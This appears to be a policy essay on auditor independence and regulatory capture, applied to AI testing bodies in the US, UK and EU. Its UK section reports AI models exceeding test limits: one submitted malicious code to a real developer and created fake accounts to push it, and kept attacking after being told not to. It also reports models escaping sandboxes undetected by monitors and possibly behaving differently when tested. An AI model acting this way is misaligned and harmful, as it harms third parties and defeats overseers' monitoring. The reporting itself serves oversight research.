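About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average, a 28% fall according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. J-PAL is the research network the four economists belong to.

The fall in pollution is less certain than the result about false reports. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations. Water pollution fell, but the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose.

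The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to be punished if auditors reported honestly. When the board's inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity over 70% of the time. It did so less than 10% of the time when pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit.

### What the experiment can't separate

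All four changes applied to the same plants, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. Without back-checks, an auditor paid a higher fee could just keep the extra money. Back-checks alone would still leave auditors with a reason to be lenient, since plants would choose whom to hire.

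The evidence on the individual parts of the new system is weaker. Reported pollution at plants under that system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, with no such jump at the other plants. This suggests that the bonus helped, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors also seemed to become more accurate at plants under the old system after a back-check there.

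The experiment is also not conclusive evidence of capture. It shows that auditors lied in the factories' favour under one set of incentives and much less under another. But the old system combined dependence on the client with low fees and almost no checking, and some auditors may have invented readings mainly to save money. An auditor of AI companies with a generous budget and a close relationship with its client could have a different problem.

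### What happened to the scheme

3ie, a non-profit that helped fund the study, reports that the board approved changes in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015. The new rules included random assignment, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors, but 3ie doesn't list paying auditors for accuracy. According to J-PAL, software made the assignments from March 2015, so neither officials nor auditors could choose who audited a plant. The board was still assigning auditors at random in 2020, according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020).

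3ie attributes the reform partly to Gujarat's unusual circumstances. The courts were already supervising pollution control, citizens were campaigning, and regulators, factories and auditors agreed that the old system didn't work. The regulator also helped run the study. AI labs and their overseers may not agree so readily that an audit system is failing.

In 2022 India's national auditor concluded that failures in the reformed scheme had defeated its purpose. CAG of India's *Other important issues*, a chapter of its report on air pollution in Gujarat, describes a review of audit reports on 26 plants from 2017 to 2019. Only six of the reports calculated the plant's total air pollution, and five of those calculations were wrong. Some readings didn't match those from the board's inspections or from automatic monitors. The board hadn't questioned the missing figures, and it kept the reports from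 the public.

The state government replied that its limits applied to concentrations, not total emissions, which fairly answers part of the criticism. The review also covered industries such as power and oil refining, whereas the experiment had covered smaller plants, so we can't tell from it whether the auditors in the experiment went back to inventing readings. But it does show that a regulator can keep random assignment and still make poor use of the results. The state had abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts in 2018, while the board's workload was growing.

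Other Indian authorities have copied parts of the design. The Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) decided to choose auditors at random and pay them itself for one category of industry. It also exempted plants in that category from routine inspections if they submitted an audit, so a bad audit can do more harm.

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) then issued national rules that require random assignment. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines, and one clause allows audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", the company behind the project. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules don't address conflicts of interest arising from who pays. Nearly half the posts at India's state pollution boards were vacant when the ministry issued the rules, so the boards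 may struggle to act on what auditors find.

### Italian towns and credit ratings

Italy tried random assignment on a larger scale. Mayors appointed the auditors who checked their towns' finances until a 2011 reform replaced their choice with a random draw. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli 2022) used the reform's gradual introduction to measure its effects. Towns with randomly assigned auditors ran better budgets and repaid more debt, mostly because they raised more tax revenue.

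The improvement was largest where auditors had been most at risk of capture. It was also larger where the auditors had more expertise, which Vannutelli says may point to a trade-off between bias and information. Random assignment breaks an auditor's ties to the mayor, but it may also bring in someone who knows less about the town.

The United States considered something similar for credit-rating agencies. The seller of a security usually chooses and pays the agency that rates it. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies had more business at stake.

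After the financial crisis, the Franken amendment to the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 proposed that a public body or an industry self-regulator assign agencies to rate structured finance products, which are securities built from bundles of loans such as mortgages. According to Chapman's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*, the law required the SEC to study the idea and then put it into effect, unless the SEC decided another system would serve investors better.

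In December 2012 the SEC's report compared central assignment with changes to an existing conflict-of-interest rule and with other ways of paying agencies. According to the law firm Orrick, it recommended a roundtable as the next step. The SEC never set up the assignment system. Congress had left it enough discretion to put off the decision, and the report didn't firmly back any of the alternatives.

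Central assignment also has a drawback for ratings. An agency that gets its work by lottery has less reason to do it well unless someone scores its accuracy. A rating can take years to prove right or wrong, whereas Gujarat's regulator could check a pollution reading within weeks.

### Applying the design to AI audits

Central payment would be the easiest part of the Gujarat design to copy for AI. It doesn't require many auditors, and the levy that funds the PCAOB is a model for collecting the money. But central payment wouldn't be enough if labs still chose their auditors, as they do under the accord, because a lab could keep looking for a lenient one.

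Random assignment is harder for AI because so few organisations can examine a frontier model. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Only six companies have signed the accord, and if three auditors shared them, each auditor would expect to meet every lab again soon and would have reason to stay on good terms with all of them. Random assignment also doesn't remove an auditor's incentive to please a lab that might later hire them. US patent examiners favoured their future employers even though they received applications roughly at random.

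An AI auditor also needs time to learn how a lab works. Where such learning takes a long time, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year. This seems sensible for AI, although a long assignment gives the auditor and the lab more time to grow close.

Back-checks would be the hardest part to transfer to AI audits. A second team can rerun a test on the same version of a model, if the lab gives it the same access, or check whether the lab kept records it had promised to keep. But two honest teams may disagree about whether a model is safe enough to release, because that is a judgement. Paying auditors to agree with a second team would encourage them to guess what that team will conclude. It could also penalise an auditor for finding a danger that the other team missed.

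If an auditor reports a way around a model's safeguards, a second team can check the finding by trying the same steps. A report of no problems is harder to check because there are no steps to repeat. Back-checks of AI audits should probably concentrate on these clean reports and look for what the first team missed.

Duflo and colleagues also mention a theoretical scheme in which an employer secretly changes something to see whether the monitor reports it. An AI regulator could have someone plant a flaw in a copy of a model and see whether the auditor finds and reports it. This would test the auditor's skill and honesty together, but only on the kinds of flaw someone thought to plant. The lab would also have to not warn the auditor.

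Better audits may not change what the labs do. In Gujarat, the factories that cleaned up were the ones that faced serious penalties, and the accord has no announced penalties. Publishing the audits might put some pressure on labs through customers, investors or courts, but the Gujarat experiment didn't test that.

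## The US government's AI testing centre

The US government's team for testing AI models is a small unit of the Commerce Department that has had three names in three years. The department set it up in November 2023, at President Biden's direction, as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in 2026, after Trump told the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* describes the order.

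When the institute was renamed for the first time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", according to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. The institute had never had the power to limit anyone, because the labs took part voluntarily.

### What the centre can do

The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards and measurement methods. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

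The centre tests unreleased American models under agreements that each lab chooses to sign. It can't make a company hand over a model or delay a release. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in 2024. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed too, and the Commerce Department announced that it had renegotiated the two earlier agreements to match the administration's priorities, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements cover tests before and after release, and related research.

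Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so the centre can test them without the developer's permission. Its published evaluations have concentrated on these models. The models NIST names in its summaries of the centre's work since mid-2025 are all Chinese, although the centre has also worked with American developers. Under Biden, the institute and the British jointly announced a pre-release test of a model.

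### The first directors

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, had worked on economic policy in Biden's White House. She joined Anthropic in March 2025 as head of beneficial deployments, according to The Daily Beast. Paul Christiano, the institute's first head of AI safety, had earlier worked at OpenAI. So people moved between the labs and the institute in both directions almost from the start. Kelly's new job doesn't show that she favoured Anthropic while in office.

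In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre. The administration pushed him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Mitchell's sources said he was still going through onboarding when the department chose someone else. The department thanked Burns and gave no reason beyond wanting to go in a different direction.

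Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the administration at the time. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, and the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk". In March David Sacks, one of Trump's main advisers on AI, had complained on X that Biden's AI staff went to work for Anthropic as soon as his administration ended. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site, reported that the post had nearly 60 million views.

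There was also a reasonable case against appointing Burns. Kubic and colleagues found that SEC accountants were more lenient on audits by their former firms for several years, and the head of a testing centre has far more influence than one reviewer. But the department could have kept Burns out of decisions about Anthropic and required him to sell any shares he held. Keeping him out of those decisions would have been awkward, because Anthropic is one of the companies that most need testing, but it was possible. Public accounts don't show whether anyone considered these measures, so it is hard to tell whether officials were worried about a conflict of interest or just disliked the company.

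The department replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. A spokesman praised Fall's "scientific leadership".

### The order to stop publishing

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that asks companies to voluntarily give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before their wider release. An earlier draft reportedly had a 90-day window. The order also set up a second, secret testing operation. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency are to develop a classified way of measuring how good models are at hacking, and the NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers.

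A week later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The centre would keep testing models and sharing results inside the government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story.

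The officials were reportedly concerned that people could misuse advanced models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. In public, a White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

The security argument has some merit, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into a network could help attackers. But the centre could have withheld those details and still published what it tested, how long it had to test and whether it found anything serious. Publication matters more for the centre than for most overseers because, like the NTSB, it has little other influence over companies.

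The centre continued to publish some work after the reported order, although AP reported in November that it had "stopped publishing its research". NIST (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 17 July, more than five weeks after the reported order. The centre later published work on that model's successor, GLM-5.3. It has also issued guidance on responding to incidents during training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI improves people's abilities.

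The exceptions suggest that the administration was still comfortable publishing findings about Chinese models. Some of those findings were favourable. NIST found GLM-5.2 potentially harder to hijack or talk out of its safeguards than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested, though it warned that users who run such a model themselves can get round its safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published in November 2025, called that model the most capable from China at its release. Still, Americans could read the government's assessments of Chinese models more easily than its assessments of the American models that most of them use.

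### Senator Budd's defence

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser on 26 June, asking them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He accepted that advanced models raise security problems, praised the NSA's expertise and said he wanted the NSA and the centre to work together. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

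Budd mostly defended the centre as a service to the industry. He called it a trusted resource for "America's top AI innovators" and didn't argue that the public needs to know when one of them has built something dangerous. OpenAI had also called for a stronger centre a few days before the Journal's report.

A company that asks for more oversight may sincerely want it, but it may also expect a friendly federal tester to reassure customers or make stricter laws look unnecessary. Either way, OpenAI's position makes it less likely that the labs as a group were behind the halt. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

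### Fall's resignation and the White House

Fall resigned in July after about three months. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would run the centre temporarily. The Commerce Department said it might name a permanent director within weeks, but it still hadn't named one in November. Straight Arrow News counted Fall as the third testing chief the administration had lost in about a year. None of the published accounts explains why he left, so his departure isn't evidence that he objected to the halt.

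AP reported in November that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who asked for anonymity. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre and responded instead with a statement about Trump's new task force, which also oversees the accord.

Critics told AP that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closer ties to Trump could bring the centre more attention and possibly more money. They might be right about the money, given how little the centre has, but an informal arrangement is a bad way to get it. Without a formal procedure, if a White House aide asks for a change to a report, there may be no record for Congress to request later.

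### What removing Burns achieved

Keeping Burns out addressed one way a company might influence the centre, but it didn't make the centre independent of political control. Fall had no reported ties to a lab, but officials still halted the centre's public reports about six weeks after his appointment.

The centre had very little protection against political control from the start. Congress gave the PCAOB its own levy and NTSB members some protection from dismissal, although both bodies still went through shake-ups. The Commerce Department, however, created the testing centre on a president's instructions. A later commerce secretary could rename it and replace its director within days, and White House officials could tell it what to publish.

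This is only one case, and nobody knows what would have happened under Burns. He might have obeyed the same instruction. His background might even have made it harder for him to resist, because officials could have dismissed any objection as a favour to Anthropic.

### Whether the labs had already captured it

A critic could reply that politicians silenced a body the labs already controlled. The centre needs a lab's consent to examine an unreleased model, and a lab that disliked one report could offer less time or a more restricted version next time. Knowing this, testers might write cautiously about American companies even if nobody threatened them, and save their harshest findings for Chinese ones. The public record roughly fits that pattern.

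The labs also benefit from criticism of their Chinese competitors. American companies have been switching to Chinese models because they are much cheaper. When officials debated restricting these models in July, Sacks argued that restrictions would mainly serve OpenAI and Anthropic, which he called a "duopoly". If he is right, both companies gain financially when the government reports on the dangers of a Chinese model.

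Carpenter and Moss would require more than a benefit to incumbents to call this capture, though, and the pattern has ordinary explanations. Chinese open-weight models are easy to obtain, the Trump administration cares a great deal about beating China, and testers who see a company's unreleased work have to keep some of it confidential. No public evidence shows that a lab got the centre to drop or soften a finding.

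The government also chose to require the labs' consent. The Biden administration relied on voluntary commitments, and Trump's order still "asks" for models, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The labs may have lobbied for this. The cut from 90 days to 30 is a good place to look for evidence. Documents showing that companies asked for the cut and that officials agreed for the companies' sake would be evidence of corrosive capture of White House policy, though not necessarily of the testers.

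Events in June also make it hard to claim that Anthropic, at least, controlled the government. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company's two most advanced models because of their hacking abilities, and Anthropic had to take them down. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes the controls as a licensing regime that could eventually reach other labs. The department lifted the controls after about two weeks. The government can therefore force a lab to act, but this power belongs to the commerce secretary, not the centre.

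The same episode shows a problem with secret testing. Anthropic announced that the centre's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That may well be true, but a company can quote only the parts of an evaluation it likes, and outsiders can't find out what else the testers wrote unless the centre publishes it. The halt therefore gives labs more control over how the public hears about their results, even if no lab wanted it.

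Some companies can also go directly to officials more senior than the centre's staff. Axios reported that Amazon took its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who doesn't directly oversee AI testing. A company with that access has little need to win over a testing centre with a $10 million budget.

The centre's dependence on the labs left it exposed to capture, but the present evidence doesn't prove that capture happened. Political control explains the events of 2026 better, because officials reportedly gave a direct instruction and reports on American models did not resume. The case for capture would be much stronger if the testing agreements let a lab block a report, or if drafts showed that the centre removed sound findings after a lab complained.

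### Where former officials went

Burns's removal and Kelly's move to Anthropic are individual cases. Two collections of careers cover more people, and they seem to conflict.

Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* followed 27 former chief AI officers of federal agencies and found that the job mostly reinforced the careers they already had. This offers little reassurance about the revolving door, because these officers didn't test or regulate the labs. They coordinate their own agency's use of AI and manage the risks, according to GovCIO Media's *Who’s in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*. Agencies could also give the title to an existing executive, as Axios (2024) reported when the first officers took up their posts, so it isn't surprising that such officers' careers continued much as before.

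The sample is also small. Even if none of the 27 had joined an AI lab, the true rate among such officers could be well above zero. At a rate of 10.5%, about 5% of random groups of 27 would include nobody who had joined one (0.895²⁷ ≈ 0.05). The study is useful evidence that a federal AI job doesn't usually turn into a new career, but it is weak evidence about testers, whose skills are closer to what labs hire for.

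The Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, searched for senior Biden officials who now work for AI companies or sit on their boards. It listed 98 of them in *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), and the total soon passed 100. OpenAI had hired 22, Anthropic 14 and Meta nine, according to the group's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026).

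These figures show that AI companies have hired many people with government experience, and they show which companies hired the most. They can't show how likely an official was to join the industry, because the project looked only for people who had joined. A hundred people would be 10% of 1,000 officials but 2.5% of 4,000. The end of an administration also puts most of its political appointees out of work at once, and the project acknowledges that Trump's cuts may have pushed out career officials who had planned to stay.

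The tracker's definition of the industry is also broad and includes chip makers, consultancies and investors as well as labs. Many of the officials had worked on defence, diplomacy or subsidies for chip factories, where they had no say over whether a model was safe. One now runs OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government. A company might hire these officials to win contracts or to have friends in a future Democratic administration, which is the project's main concern.

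Sacks and the Revolving Door Project both object to Biden officials joining Anthropic, but for nearly opposite reasons. Sacks cited the hires to support his complaint that Biden's team had tried to centralise AI, which is close to Dickinson's fear that regulation will entrench the leading companies. The project expects the hires to lead to lax regulation. The hires alone don't show which of them is right, because both theories predict them.

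A better study would list everyone who has worked at the testing centre since 2023, including those who never joined a lab, and record where they worked before and after. If the government released the unpublished evaluations, researchers could check whether testers had been more lenient towards their former or future employers, much as Tabakovic and Wollmann did for patent examiners. The centre is so small that only a large bias would show up.

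## The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does much the same job as the American testing centre but is far larger. It has kept publishing critical findings about American models after officials reportedly told its US counterpart to stop. It also recruited some of its most senior researchers from the labs it tests, so if hiring from industry makes an overseer lenient, the effect should be visible at AISI.

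### How the institute began and who works there

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Sunak announced it that November at a Bletchley Park summit. He now argues that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", although three of them helped convince him that the matter was urgent.

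The government has backed the institute with £360 million, and it has roughly 100 staff from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer until September 2026, previously worked on governance at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, previously worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The people in charge of the institute have mostly come from outside these companies. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, is a technology investor, and Adam Beaumont, its interim director in the spring of 2026, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ. Henry de Zoete, the current chief executive, previously advised Sunak on AI.

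Staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000, which is high for the civil service, but The Star reports that many of them gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, and that some call the job a "tour of duty". People who give up that much money probably aren't seeking a slightly better job offer, but the labs are the obvious place for them to work when their tour ends.

Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute. The sale removed a very large conflict of interest at great cost to him, since Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion.

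Leung had a different kind of conflict. While serving as the institute's chief technology officer, she was also the prime minister's adviser on AI, a job that included supporting economic growth. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the AI minister credits her with building the institute and establishing "AI Growth Zones", which are meant to attract data centres. Congress took the NTSB out of the transport department to avoid combining such roles. Leung gave up both full-time posts at the end of September for personal reasons. She became the institute's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford, so she didn't leave for a lab.

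Matt Clifford, another former adviser to the prime minister on AI, joined Anthropic. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, objected that he had taken a global lobbying role there while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Her complaint was about ARIA, not the institute, but a lab that can hire the prime minister's former advisers has ways to influence British policy that don't involve the institute's testers.

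### What the labs can withhold

Like the American centre, the institute has no regulatory power, so a lab can refuse to hand over an unreleased model or limit the testing. The institute's researchers also don't learn how the companies train their leading models.

The British government signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025, none of which obliges a company to submit its next model for testing. The agreements cover security research, the use of the companies' products in public services and, in OpenAI's case, possible investment in Britain. The government therefore has reasons to stay on good terms with the companies its institute tests.

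Labs benefit from cooperating with the institute. Xander Davies, who leads its team that tries to break models' safeguards, told the New York Times that companies fix the problems his team finds and report back. His team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it released findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

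The institute publishes a good deal under its own name but keeps much of its research private, sharing it with certain government agencies and companies. Its first published test results, in May 2024, identified models only by colours. It now names most of them, though in a December 2026 report it gave one model the codename DERWENT and didn't disclose who made it. The institute's testing agreements with the labs aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether a company can delay or block a report.

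Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, and ministers later spoke of putting the institute on a statutory footing. By mid-November 2026 the government hadn't introduced a bill. In September, after OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked another company, Onwurah asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Later that month the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told the chair of a different committee only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

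A law could also protect the institute from ministers. It is now a directorate of a government department, so a minister who disliked its reports could probably stop them as easily as the White House reportedly stopped the American ones.

### The investigation of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026 the institute was testing how well models could hack a simulated network. It had given them internet access and turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems. A week later, AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that models had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

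In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real developer's software project and created fake accounts to press for its approval. Nobody approved the code. The institute found no real harm, but it paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most testing about two months later (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

The institute then investigated whether Mythos 5 had simply been mistaken about who was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in simulation and added evidence that the developer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, when asked, that an attack would do harm and was out of bounds. But it kept attacking in every sample they observed, even after 16 additions. When they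 also explicitly told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the other six models they tested also frequently attacked after similar admissions.

These serious criticisms of Anthropic's product are hard to explain as a favour to the company. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggested improved training may have helped newer models behave better, but the institute couldn't rule out that the models had recognised a test and behaved accordingly. If the institute is right to be cautious, good results in later tests are less reassuring than they look.

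The institute had its own interest in blaming the model, though, because doing so takes some attention away from its mistakes. It had left the internet open, and errors in some of its challenges put the network needed for the solution off limits. Anthropic had the opposite incentive, so it helps that both published on the same day and had seen the unredacted transcripts. They had agreed that only a few researchers on each side could read these transcripts, which the institute is also giving to METR for a separate review.

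### The December findings

On 1 December the institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it had built. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had spent five months on the network and hadn't planted a way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. De Zoete wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

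The institute acknowledged that it had switched off the models' safeguards for the test and that a setup error had made the task somewhat easier. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) therefore warns that the results don't show what the models do for ordinary users.

This is weaker evidence of independence than the Mythos 5 investigation, because even a captured institute would have had little reason to suppress the results. The institute concluded that they supported OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for hacking, a rating OpenAI gave its own models using a threshold it wrote. A finding that a model is extremely capable can also help to sell it, or encourage governments to treat its maker as indispensable. The finding may still be true and worth publishing.

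The next day the institute reported that it is becoming harder for people or software to catch AI systems doing something they shouldn't. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". One of these properties is that models write out their reasoning. Without showing its working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The previous best was about six minutes.

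The institute also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. DERWENT did so in 32%. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs across all sandboxes. If it refused as often in the weakest one, it escaped undetected in about one in six of all its runs there. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

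This finding is more awkward for the labs than the hacking result, because they rely on monitors to supervise models they can't fully trust. It also applies to more than one company, so it is hard to dismiss as a favour to a competitor. But a trend across the industry embarrasses each company less than a fault in its own product would, and one developer avoids even that embarrassment because the codename DERWENT conceals its identity.

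### What the published findings leave out

All seven models in the replay of the July incident and all three named in the Zero Energy results came from Anthropic or OpenAI. The institute expects to test other companies' models on Zero Energy later. The Star reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Google's Gemini, but the public can't use the newer replay and Zero Energy results to compare Google with its rivals. Google may have been slower to provide access, or the institute may have started with the models it thought most dangerous.

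The institute's findings also can't stop a release. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI launched the model the following week, and the institute's report on Zero Energy came out about two weeks later. OpenAI presumably heard the results sooner, and it published its own "Critical" rating at the launch. But the institute couldn't have delayed the launch if it had disagreed with the decision.

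The published record is still better evidence than the staff's CVs. It gives no sign that the institute's former OpenAI staff protected that company, or that Hogarth's history with Anthropic protected Mythos 5. To call this capture, Carpenter and Moss would need evidence that a lab's influence changed a decision, and nothing public shows that. However, the institute is only three years old, and Bernstein would expect it to be vigorous at that age. The record also can't rule out subtler leniency, like the patent examiners', which shows up only across many decisions.

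A more convincing test would use a list of every model the institute has asked to access, including the requests that were refused, with the date and terms of access and the reason for withholding any report. Publishing that list would reveal few technical secrets. If the institute got less access after an adverse finding, or published fewer adverse findings about the companies that gave it the most access, there would be good reason to suspect capture.

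### Criticism of the institute's focus

Some critics worry less that the institute will favour particular labs than that it shares the labs' outlook. The institute concentrates on the risks of hacking, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of people, and the labs' own safety policies cover many of the same risks. Many people at both belong to the AI safety movement, a loose network of researchers and donors who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Critics think this focus on future disasters diverts effort from harm that AI already causes, such as discrimination in welfare or housing decisions.

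Their complaint grew stronger in February 2025, when the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The change suited companies that would rather not have a government body examine their products for discrimination. It also suited the British government, which wanted good relations with the new Trump administration, so political control explains the change at least as well as capture does.

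Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, replied that the institute's work wouldn't change. The institute has kept some of its broader interests. It published a large study of how chatbots persuade people, which found that they can shift political opinions. Its research on whether models follow their instructions, which produced the Mythos 5 investigation, also goes well beyond protecting computers from criminals. But none of this work addresses the complaint about discrimination. In November 2026, human rights groups were still asking the government for a law on discrimination and an independent regulator to enforce it.

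People in the safety movement aren't necessarily loyal to the labs. Hogarth wrote in 2023 that companies should slow down their race to build very powerful AI, which most of their investors did not want. Shared beliefs could make the institute's staff tougher on dangers they already fear and less likely to look for others. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. Because no law requires the labs to give the institute early access to their models, it gets that access only through friendly relations with them.

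## The EU's AI Office and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Office has legal powers that the American and British testing bodies lack. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which can now demand information from AI companies, fine them and take a model off the European market. But the AI Act of 2024, the law it enforces, states the companies' duties only in general terms. A code of practice supplies the details, and the companies took part in drafting it, so they may have influenced the standards they are held to.

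### What the Act requires and what signing gains

Under the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

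The code, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary and creates no new legal duties, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. But a company can show that it complies with the Act by following the code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this involves less paperwork and gives more legal certainty than proving compliance another way. The Act also requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the code when setting a fine. The labs would therefore gain a lot from a lenient code.

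### Who drafted the code

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts, many of them academics, to lead the drafting. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, chaired one of the four working groups. The experts started in September 2024 and published three drafts before the final version. About 1,000 participants from companies, campaign groups and universities could comment, and model developers also had separate workshops with the experts.

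In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, said that tech companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and weakened the rules, drawing on interviews and lobbying documents (Euronews, 2025). In one of these documents, quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, reported that the Commission had also given leading US companies private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. The two groups then prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman alleging that consultancies helping with the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*).

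The Commission said it held separate workshops for the model providers because the code was mainly addressed to them, and it promised to share minutes with the other participants. This is a good reason to ask the labs whether a proposed test is feasible, since hardly anyone else would know. But it doesn't justify showing them a later version of the text than their critics could see, and the minutes would not remove that advantage.

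### What changed between the drafts

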